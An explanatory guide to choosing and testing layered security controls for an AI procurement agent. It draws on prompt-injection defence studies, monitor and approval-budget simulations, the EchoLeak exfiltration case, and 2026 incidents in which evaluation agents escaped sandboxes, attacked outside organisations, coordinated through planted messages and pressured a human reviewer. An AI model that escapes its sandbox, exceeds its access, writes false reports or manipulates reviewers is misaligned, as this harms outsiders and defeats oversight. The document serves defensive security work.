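"The Economics of Information Security Investment" considers the formula S(z) = v/(αz + 1), where z is additional security spending, v and S(z) are the chances that an attack succeeds before and after that spending, and α measures how productive the spending is. If a successful attack would lose the firm $400,000, α is 0.00001 and v is 50%, the firm should spend about $41,400. Spending $100,000 would halve the success rate and prevent $100,000 of expected loss, leaving no net gain. If v were 25% or less, the firm should spend nothing more.

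For two families of such formulas, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Gordon-Loeb Model for Investing in Information Security* (2007) presents this as a general limit, but other formulas can justify spending nearly the whole expected loss. The model also excludes catastrophic losses and assumes a single threat whose frequency doesn't change with the defences, so it can't represent attackers who move from A to C.

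Research on attack graphs, which are maps of the steps open to an attacker, often uses the worst path instead. *Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph* (Buczkowski, Malacaria and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which a defender can afford two of four controls. The strongest control cuts an attacker's chance of success on the steps it guards to 10%, and two others cut it to 20%. Pairing the strongest with one of those two leaves a route open, so the attacker always succeeds, while pairing it with the other limits the attacker's chance of success to 20%.

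They also modelled a utility company's control system. A low-cost set of controls reduced the best attack's success rate from 27% to 5%. The next set they examined cost more than four times as much and reduced the rate to 2.5%. These figures are better for comparing options than for predicting breaches, because the researchers graded most controls by judgement and estimated each attack step's probability from a count of known cases.

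The worst-path criterion helps decide where to put the next control, but not whether that control is worth its cost. It should also account for losses, since a 40% chance of a wrongly booked delivery matters less than a 5% chance of a fraudulent payment. A sensible approach is to rank paths by success rate multiplied by loss, put the next control on the worst one, and use expected loss to decide when to stop adding controls. Every severe path should still have at least two independent controls, because estimates of attack frequency are too uncertain to justify fewer.

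Software can search for good combinations of controls. *Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs* (2019) describes a planner that blocks each attack path as early as possible and adds redundant controls if the budget allows. Early blocking suits an agent less well because the first step of an attack is often the agent reading an email, and controls at that step rely on judgement. The payee rule at the end of the path is more dependable.

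Applications to agents are recent. Xu and colleagues describe ATAG, which extends an established attack-graph tool to systems of language-model agents. *AgentLens* (2026) traces paths from an agent's inputs to its critical operations and ranks them. The ranking helps auditors with limited budgets decide which paths to test, but not which controls to buy. Asking a language model to choose the controls is risky on a large map. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), models given a graph and a budget made choices clearly worse than the best one on larger graphs. The procurement map is small enough to compare controls in a spreadsheet instead.

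### Adding controls one at a time

A company can also measure a control's added value directly. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) did this in *RATION*, using a system that sets limits for each task, some from the user's request and others from records of similar tasks. They switched on four controls in turn and ran the same attacks each time, on telecom tasks and a separate set of open-ended tasks.

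| Controls switched on | Telecom: attacks that succeeded | Telecom: ordinary tasks completed | Open-ended: attacks that succeeded | Open-ended: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 75.5% | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Requested limits on each action | 17.2% | 71.8% | 22.4% | 65.0% |
| Plus requested limits on totals | 14.7% | 71.8% | 9.1% | 65.0% |
| Plus a list of tools that similar tasks used | 6.4% | 70.0% | 5.9% | 70.0% |
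| Plus limits on total activity, from similar tasks | 6.4% | 72.7% | 1.4% | 63.3% |

The last control stopped no more attacks on the telecom tasks, but it stopped about three-quarters of the remaining attacks on the open-ended tasks. The share of open-ended tasks completed fell from 70.0% to 63.3%, which may be chance because those figures have margins of error of about 12 points. Each control's measured benefit also depends on the order in which the controls were added, because it counts only attacks that the earlier ones missed.

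In tests by RATION's developers, a control's token use was a poor guide to its protection. On the telecom tasks, a rival defence, Progent, used 2.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent and let 30.5% of attacks through, while RATION used 1.3 times as many and let 6.4% through. Attackers who adapted to RATION raised that rate to 15.7%, mostly by exploiting tool descriptions, which the developers had assumed were trustworthy.

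### False blocks and human attention

If five controls each wrongly stop 2% of legitimate actions, and do so independently, together they stop

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

Five controls that each wrongly block 2% of legitimate payments would together block about 9.6% of them if their errors were independent. For 200 legitimate payments a day, that is about 19. If all five tended to block the same payments, the combined rate could be as low as 2%. Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted. With independent errors, a task with ten actions, each of which has to pass all five controls, would be wrongly blocked at least once 64% of the time.

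One badly matched control can cause most of the false alarms. *Parallax* (2026) reports a test with 50 legitimate software development actions, in which the default settings blocked none and the strictest blocked 18. A single classifier caused 14 of those 18. It had been trained on injected text, and it misread ordinary file, email and web actions as attacks. The false alarm rate also depends on where a control is placed. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents that act in physical settings. One guardrail raised false alarms on 2.68% of safe tasks when it checked the agent's perception, and on 18.39% when it checked the plan. Agents finished fewer tasks when their guardrails raised more false alarms.

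Some false blocks are hard to notice. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences for an agent's memory, the kind that might guard path D, on conversations without attacks. Together they increased token use by 4.5% and had no detectable effect on accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few points. But one defence, used alone, withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 withheld memories found that only 2 had been withheld for a good reason. The procurement team should therefore count what a control withholds as well as the tasks that fail.

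Approval requests use up reviewers' attention, which is harder to measure. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes less reliable with each one. When this reviewer saw all 125 actions in a deliberately difficult set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones did. This pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, and no real reviewers took part.

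Fewer permission requests don't guarantee careful answers. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote their own permission rules saw fewer prompts about actions that went too far, but approved more of them. Users had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead under those rules. Other users skip review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 incident reports, and in 80 of those 105 the user had turned on automatic approval.

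### Monitors, filters and reviewers compared

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports a November study that compared many of these controls on the same 13 tasks. The agent had 12 tools, including ones that send email, run commands and change industrial settings. A separate program checked whether any completed action went beyond the user's request.

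They built four policy engines, which they call monitors. The weakest checks only whether the task may use a tool. The second adds simple checks on the values in each call, and the third hardens those checks against tricks such as misleading web addresses. The strongest allows only what the task requires and stops confidential data from leaving. From weakest to strongest, the monitors would admit 27, 18, 6 and 1 of the 33 working variants of the attacks.

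#### Runs with real models

The real-model runs used two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attacks and 78 ordinary runs for each model and defence. The filters were a protective instruction, spotlighting (which marks outside text) and a model-based detector.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, 7B | Ordinary tasks completed, 1.5B | Ordinary tasks completed, 7B |
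|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Protective instruction | 65% | 55% | 59% | 100% |
| Instruction and spotlighting | 42% | 40% | 54% | 100% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| Monitor 1: list of permitted tools | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Monitor 2: simple value checks | 10% | 21% | 73% | 100% |
| Monitor 3: hardened value checks | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
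| Monitor 4: task-specific permissions | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |
| Monitor 4, spotlighting and detector | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

With the strongest monitor in place, the models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the monitor blocked nearly all of these actions. Every attack that got through came from one task, in which the agent wrote a false report that the monitor had no grounds to block. The monitor also increased the smaller model's completion rate, because it blocked that model's own unauthorised actions. Hardening the value checks made almost no difference here, since the attacks were fixed and didn't try different ways of writing the same value.

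Adding spotlighting and the detector to the strongest monitor stopped the remaining attacks. The larger model's completion rate didn't drop, but the smaller one's fell from 71% to 44%. The same controls could therefore be well worth adding for one agent but impractical for another.

#### Simulations

The simulations used the same tasks and monitors, but formulas determined how often the model obeyed an attacker and how often a human reviewer caught a bad action. The simulations included a compromised model that always obeyed and tried every available attack. Aljumaily and colleagues scored harm from 0 to 10 according to the tool involved.

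| Simulated defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Single disguised attack succeeded | Compromised model succeeded | Average harm from compromised model | Approval requests per ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 63% | 100% | 10.00 | 0 |
| Spotlighting and detector | 96% | 7% | 100% | 10.00 | 0 |
| Strongest monitor | 98% | 4% | 23.1% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Monitor and filters | 93% | 0.3% | 23.1% | 0.69 | 0 |
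| Monitor and approval of severe actions | 97% | 4% | 23.1% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Monitor, approval and taint-triggered review | 97% | 1% | 8.7% | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Approval and taint-triggered review, no monitor | 99% | 18% | 100% | 10.00 | 0.60 |

The filters cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 4% to 0.3%, but the rate with a compromised model stayed at 23.1%, and task completion fell from 98% to 93%. Filters are meant to keep a model from obeying hostile text, so they don't help when the model obeys it regardless. The 23.1% is three of the 13 tasks, all involving harmful uses of permitted actions, such as a false report or an approved email with a phishing link.

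Requiring approval for severe actions added no protection, because the monitor had already blocked every attack severe enough to reach the reviewer. Taint-triggered review lowered the compromised model's success rate to 8.7%. Once the agent had read untrusted content, a person also had to approve less severe actions, including writing files, and a person can notice a false report that the monitor would allow.

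The approval step may still be worth keeping in case the monitor is missing rules. When each of the monitor's rules had a one-in-five chance of being missing, average harm was 1.62 with the monitor alone, 1.36 with approval added, and 0.80 with both approval and taint-triggered review added. A team that calculates a control's value only while everything else works will tend to remove its backups, so it should repeat the calculation with each existing control switched off.

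Without a monitor, human review failed completely against a compromised model, which could keep sending requests until the reviewer made a mistake. Aljumaily and colleagues therefore tested an approval budget, which automatically refuses requests beyond a set number per session. With no monitor, severe actions occurred in 17.3% of sessions with a budget of one request, 37.4% with two and 97.8% with eight. A budget of one reduced completed tasks from 99.5% to 95.4%. With the strongest monitor also in place, a budget of one lowered average harm from 0.24 to 0.04 and reduced completed tasks by only half a percentage point, while a budget of two barely helped.

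The monitor results are more reliable than those for filters and reviewers. The formula for obedience didn't fit the smaller real model. In the simulations, every combination of filters eventually failed against a persistent attacker, whereas the detector stopped every fixed attack on the larger real model. No human reviewer took part in any test. But the monitor also had an advantage, because its permissions matched the judging program's definition of an authorised action. A company would have to write those permissions itself and would make some mistakes.

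### Proportion, and removing a tool instead

An agent that drafts answers about the canteen menu, holds no private data and can't send anything needs little beyond a login, a narrow credential and a log. An attacker could at most make it give a wrong answer, so a model judge would probably cost more than it saved. The team should judge the stakes by what the agent can reach, not by its job description. Even an agent that only books deliveries is high-stakes if it uses the purchasing department's credentials. Moving the bookings to a separate agent that can open only the calendar would remove the need for most other controls on that work.

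Removing a tool or permission can close a path even when the model is compromised, and it needs no classifier or reviewer. If, for illustration, buyers ask about contracts in only one session in twenty, the agent could go without archive access in the other nineteen, which would close path B in those sessions. Many organisations could start by removing permissions that nobody uses. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary.

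Choi also extends Gordon and Loeb's model to a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI as well as how much to spend on security. The firm's profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

where α is the extent of deployment, d is security spending, θ is the AI's capability, μ is the firm's readiness to use it and λ is the severity of a breach. When some security spending is worthwhile, the most profitable extent of deployment works out as

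α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

This falls as capability rises whenever θ is less than λ, so a firm can have reason to use AI less as it improves. The result depends on the assumption that more capable systems receive broader access. If the firm holds access at a fixed level a, the last term becomes 2√(λa), and better AI always justifies wider use. The result is theoretical, but it gives a financial reason to restrict access before buying a more capable model.

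Removing tools or permissions can also prevent useful work. Buczkowski and colleagues rated taking away employees' permissions at 1 for direct cost and 40 for inconvenience, the highest inconvenience score of any action they listed. In tests by Du and colleagues, a defence called Tool Filter, which limits the tools available to the agent, reduced successful attacks on one benchmark from 38.7% to 11.2%, but it also reduced ordinary tasks completed from 80.7% to 29.0%. On the open-ended tasks, it stopped every attack, but the agent completed nothing. CaMeL also reduces the number of tasks completed, though less severely. Before removing any tools, the team should check its logs to see which ones each kind of task has needed.

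Taking data or a tool away from an agent makes most sense where protection would be very expensive. In the second family of formulas that Gordon and Loeb studied, with the same L and α as before, spending is worthwhile only when an attack's chance of success is between roughly 10% and 70%. Above that range, the money buys too little protection. The company can then remove the agent's access and have an employee do that part of the job.

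## Testing the whole set and learning from incidents

The procurement team now has a set of controls it can afford and a table of the paths each one should block. The table could still be wrong, because somebody may have misconfigured a control or overlooked a way around it. Four tests compare the table with the running system. It makes sense to run them from cheapest to most expensive, since hiring expert attackers to find a fault that a simple check would have caught wastes money.

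The tests should run on a copy of the system with invented suppliers, a payment system that moves no money and a mail server that delivers only to test addresses. Before every run, the team should confirm that the copy can't reach the real systems. In 2026, three AI organisations discovered that agents in their tests had attacked outsiders.

### Each rule alone

The easiest test feeds each fixed rule a list of inputs and compares its decisions with the correct ones. For the payee rule, the list would include a supplier's correct account number, the same number with extra spaces, a stranger's account, an empty field and a different supplier's account. The last case is easy to forget, but a rule that only checks whether the account is in the supplier list would let one supplier collect another's payment. Testers should also stop the policy engine and check that the payment system then refuses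 payments.

Ordinary code gives the same answer to the same input, so each test case needs only one run, and the team can rerun the whole list automatically after every change. A test with $9,149.00 would have exposed the flaw in the refund rule that looked for the characters "149.00".

A pass shows that the rule works correctly in those cases, but not that every payment goes through the rule or that the supplier list is accurate.

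### One control off at a time

The removal test checks whether the system depends on any single control. Testers force one control to allow everything, try an attack on each path it guards, and see whether money or contract terms get out. They then restore that control and move on to the next. To test the reading agent, they hand the raw email to the acting agent, and to test the employee's approval, they make it automatic.

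If the model ignores the planted text, the attack fails in the test even though the other controls might not have stopped it. The testers should then enter the harmful tool call by hand and check which controls, if any, block it.

Anything that several controls rely on needs to be tested in the same way. The testers would have had to put a false account in the supplier list to discover that the payee rule, the approval and the supplier notice all relied on it. Switching off the three controls one by one would not have revealed this, because the list would still have been correct. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend chaos testing, which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest responds. Corrupting the supplier list is a small example.

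If nothing leaks when testers turn off one control, either the other controls stop the same leaks or that control does nothing. Testers can find out which by turning it back on and turning off the rest. Deep and colleagues tested a layered chatbot that leaked only after they removed its output filter, so the filter was stopping leaks that the other layers missed.

A clean removal test means that at least one other control guards each path, but it gives little evidence of how hard that control is to beat.

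### A script in place of the model

The compromised-model test replaces the agent's model with a short program that has the same tools and credentials and requests the worst actions it can. The program proposes payments to unknown accounts, very large payments to known accounts, and long runs of small payments. It opens every contract it can and tries to send each one to every address it can reach. It saves false bank details in the notes, tries to edit the supplier list and the policy engine's rules, and writes the approver a convincing explanation for these actions. The testers judge the result from the payment system's and mail server's own records.

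The result holds regardless of what might have turned the model hostile, and the test is easy to repeat. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour when they are being evaluated. This could make a test of the real model unreliable, but it doesn't affect a test that uses a script in the model's place.

The most informative version combines the script with the removal test. For the procurement agent's improved set of controls, the results should look like this:

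| Switched off while the script runs | What the script can achieve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Overpay a genuine supplier |
| Payee rule | Nothing more, if the employee who approves new accounts phones the supplier |
| Approval of new accounts | Nothing more |
| Payment delay and notice | Nothing more |
| Nothing, but the supplier list contains a false account | Nothing more, if the employee phones the number in the signed contract |
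| Outbound recipient list | Send one supplier's contracts to a stranger |
| Credential limited to one supplier's contracts | Send competitors' terms to a supplier whose mailbox an attacker controls |
| Filter on images in answers | Leak one supplier's terms through the buyer's browser |

The first row shows a gap in the design. No control compares the payment amount with the purchase order, so a dishonest supplier could collect far more than it was owed. The team should add that check and run the script again.

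The last three rows show that path B has no spare protection against a compromised model. The path's other control, the reading agent, can't help when the acting agent's model is already compromised. The working rule permits this, but the owner should accept the risk knowingly.

A capable model might discover an unknown flaw in the software around it, whereas a script requests only what its author thought of. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out a check for organisations that test its unreleased models on hacking tasks. Before the real runs, the model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. The owner of a coding agent should run this check, but the owner of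 the procurement agent could reasonably skip it because that agent can't run code.

### An adaptive attacker against the whole system

In the final test, skilled people or automated attackers try to cause a severe outcome and change their approach after each failure. They should have the design documents and start with access that a real attacker could have, such as a stranger's email address, a genuine supplier's mailbox or control of the scheduling tool.

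*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the value of this test. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team attacked each defence separately, using an online competition with more than 500 participants and automated methods that learned from earlier results.

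| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or marks in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | More than 95% for each |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for the others |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, more than 90% for the others |
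| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

Fixed attacks had made these defences look much stronger. On the same agent benchmark, those attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences in the table and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

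These percentages describe what a determined attacker can find with plenty of computing power, not the chance that one hostile email will work. Some of the automated attacks also received the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. All 12 defences rely in some way on how a model responds to text. The results are a strong reason not to treat such a defence as a boundary, but they don't show that an attacker's text could make a payee rule accept the wrong account.

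In later tests of agent defences, attackers also did better when they adapted to the defence, though the size of the effect varied. Attackers who adapted to RATION more than doubled their success rate. The increase was much smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found, but the attackers and tasks were also different.

On a selected set of scenarios in the study, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke every scenario. If the procurement team can run only automated attacks, it should therefore treat a good result with caution. Nasr and colleagues also found that models which grade attacks can be fooled, so they checked every success by hand. The procurement team can judge success more easily by checking whether test money reached the wrong account.

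Even a thorough adaptive test can only fail to break the system. Another attacker, with more time or a new idea, might succeed.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts on path A and none succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a rate of 1%, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A system that let through 1% of attacks would block all 300 attempts in a test only about 5% of the time. If none of the 300 succeed, the testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is no higher than about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes. A single success in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6% and gives the team a working attack to study. After a fix, the team restarts the count.

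The attempts have to be independent, and 300 rewordings of the same email are closer to one attempt than to 300. An adaptive attacker's messages aren't independent either, because each builds on the last, so it makes sense to count a whole campaign as one attempt, from the first message until the attacker succeeds or gives up. Ten campaigns without a success still leave an upper bound of about 26% on the attacker's success rate. The campaigns also have to be long enough, since leak rates can rise sharply in longer tests.

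The bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. A developer who tried 300 fixed attacks on one of the 12 defences might truthfully have reported an attack success rate of a few per cent at most, even though an adaptive attacker would have broken the defence nearly every time.

### EchoLeak: three controls and no limit

EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot that used an image to send out private data, crossed two boundaries. A stranger's email reached the model, and company data left through the user's browser. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the first-hand account from Aim Labs, which found several versions of the attack and reported them to Microsoft.

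*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) identifies three Microsoft controls on this path. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions but missed an email that read like an ordinary business request. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but didn't recognise every kind of link. A browser policy blocked images from unapproved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from elsewhere on request.

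Two of these controls were fixed rules that no text could change, and both had gaps. A removal test might well have missed the problem, because with any one control off, the other two would still have stopped the attacks Microsoft knew about. Somebody found a way past all three only by attacking the assembled system.

The path lacked a limiting control. Copilot could process a stranger's email in the same session in which it could read everything the user could. Willison (2025) called the attack another case of the lethal trifecta and noted that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside text apart from internal documents and basing access on where content came from. In the procurement agent, the credential that covers only one supplier's contracts would limit the loss even if every filter failed.

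Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, before the details became public. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Other owners can still learn from the browser policy, and their testers should check whether each approved destination will forward requests elsewhere.

### The AI Security Institute's open connection

The incidents of July 2026 show how controls fail when an agent goes beyond its task. They don't indicate how often an office agent would misbehave, because the agents involved had the task of practising hacking, with some safeguards off.

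The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made 122 runs with seven models to compare two simulated networks that it uses to measure agents' hacking skills, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it.

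The agents crossed the boundary between the organisation and the outside world without having to break out of the sandbox. They also crossed the boundary between agents, because one left public messages that later agents found and used. With the connection open and the filters off, outsiders' main protection was the models' own restraint. AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, since it hadn't been clear that trained models needed that instruction.

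AISI's general security monitoring was a second control, but it could only detect the behaviour. It raised an alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Before the alarm, a human reviewer on the software project had refused the malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people's vigilance.

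AISI had judged the open connection acceptable for earlier, less capable models, and it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Its other evaluations already had finer controls on network access, and it is now adding the same controls to these evaluations.

### OpenAI's package server

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, started with no direct internet access. They needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal server that supplied these. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents found previously unknown flaws in the server, used it to reach the internet, and left one another messages on it. They crossed the trust boundaries with a third-party component, with other agents and with the outside world.

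OpenAI relied on more than one layer of isolation. When an agent broke out of its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, separate network controls blocked the connection. The agent then went through the package server, which those controls allowed it to reach. Both layers made an exception for that server, much as Microsoft's browser policy approved a service that would forward requests.

Monitoring also partly worked. On 27 June, a tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning. They traced it to the evaluation and decided they didn't need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the server had failed, staff found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it, blocked the flaws they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet through a different flaw the next day, and from 11 to 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production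 systems. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July.

This gives the procurement team reason to rehearse alarms with the people who will receive them, and to repeat the whole set of tests after an incident, since fixing the known vulnerability may not block the attack route. OpenAI now calls for multiple independent controls for each security objective, and plans to have its own models attack its defences regularly.

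Impossible tasks made the problem worse, because agents that couldn't succeed properly kept looking for another way. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The procurement team should test the agent with some requests it can't properly complete, such as paying an invoice with no matching order, and check that it stops and tells the buyer.

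### Anthropic's missing second control

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company had left the connection open, and the models only had to use it to cross the boundary with the outside world.

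There was no effective second control in this case. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied mostly on one safeguard, the correct set-up of the test environment. Nobody had checked that the network was closed, no monitor could intervene during a run, and the prompt didn't specify which systems were off limits. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

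These events were so rare that most tests would have missed them. A random sample of 300 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six. Checking the network connection before each evaluation would have been far more reliable than watching samples of the agents' behaviour.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it thought the models had attacked real systems mainly because they believed everything was a simulation. It later concluded that they had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

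Replaying an incident is also a good way to test new controls. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and that the classifiers in its coding agent's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic built some of these monitors after the incidents, so their success partly reflects hindsight. The missed incident is more informative, and it gives whoever reviews the procurement agent's payments another reason to rely on the company's own records instead of the agent's explanation.

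### An acceptance list for the reviewer

Somebody who didn't build the system should review it before it goes live, and should ask for evidence on each point.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the map include every severe outcome, starting point and path? | A dated map that covers notes, other agents and outside tools |
| Does every path to a severe outcome have two controls with no shared dependency? | The path table, with everything each control relies on |
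| Does at least one of them work when the model is compromised? | Results of the script test |
| What becomes possible when each control, or anything it relies on, fails? | Results of the removal test, and a named person who accepts each weak point |
| What is the worst the script achieved with every control on? | The largest payment and the most sensitive disclosure, from the systems' own records |
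| Who attacked the assembled system, and what did they know? | The attackers' starting points, time allowed and every success |
| How low a success rate do the tests support? | The number of independent attempts or campaigns, and the resulting bound |
| Who receives each alarm, and can that person stop the agent alone? | A timed drill, including one outside office hours |
| Can the company cancel payments, revoke credentials and remove false notes? | A timed rehearsal on the test copy |
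| Can buyers still do their work? | False blocks and approval requests per day |
| Is the live system the one that the team tested? | Matching versions of the model, tools, rules and settings |
| What will trigger the next test? | A list of changes, with a person responsible for each |

The agent should not launch if the answer to either the question about two controls or the one about a compromised model is "no". The reviewer may accept other weaknesses for a limited time if the agent starts with less access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend introducing agents in phases, expanding their access and autonomy only as experience supports it. The procurement agent could begin by drafting payments for an employee to enter.

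### Changes that require retesting

Five kinds of change can invalidate earlier results even when nobody has touched the controls.

| Change | What it could reopen | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model may resist fewer attacks, summarise emails differently or judge actions differently | Attacks on the whole system, including the adaptive test |
| New tool | The agent may gain another way to cause harm or send data out | The map, the script and the removal test |
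| New permission | The agent may be able to change something that a control relies on, such as the supplier list | The map, the script and the removal test |
| New memory feature | Hostile text may reach later sessions or other users | The script and the adaptive test, across several sessions |
| New data source | Attackers may gain another place to start | The map, and the adaptive test from that source |

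A provider may also switch model versions without notice, so the live system should record which version answered and alert the team when it changes.

OpenAI warns that gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, none of which looks important to security. The rule checks and the script take little enough effort to run every night, which would catch many of these gaps. The adaptive test takes much more, so the team might run it once a year and after any change that calls for it. The company should keep using the old version until the new one passes, and keep a copy afterwards in case it has to switch back.
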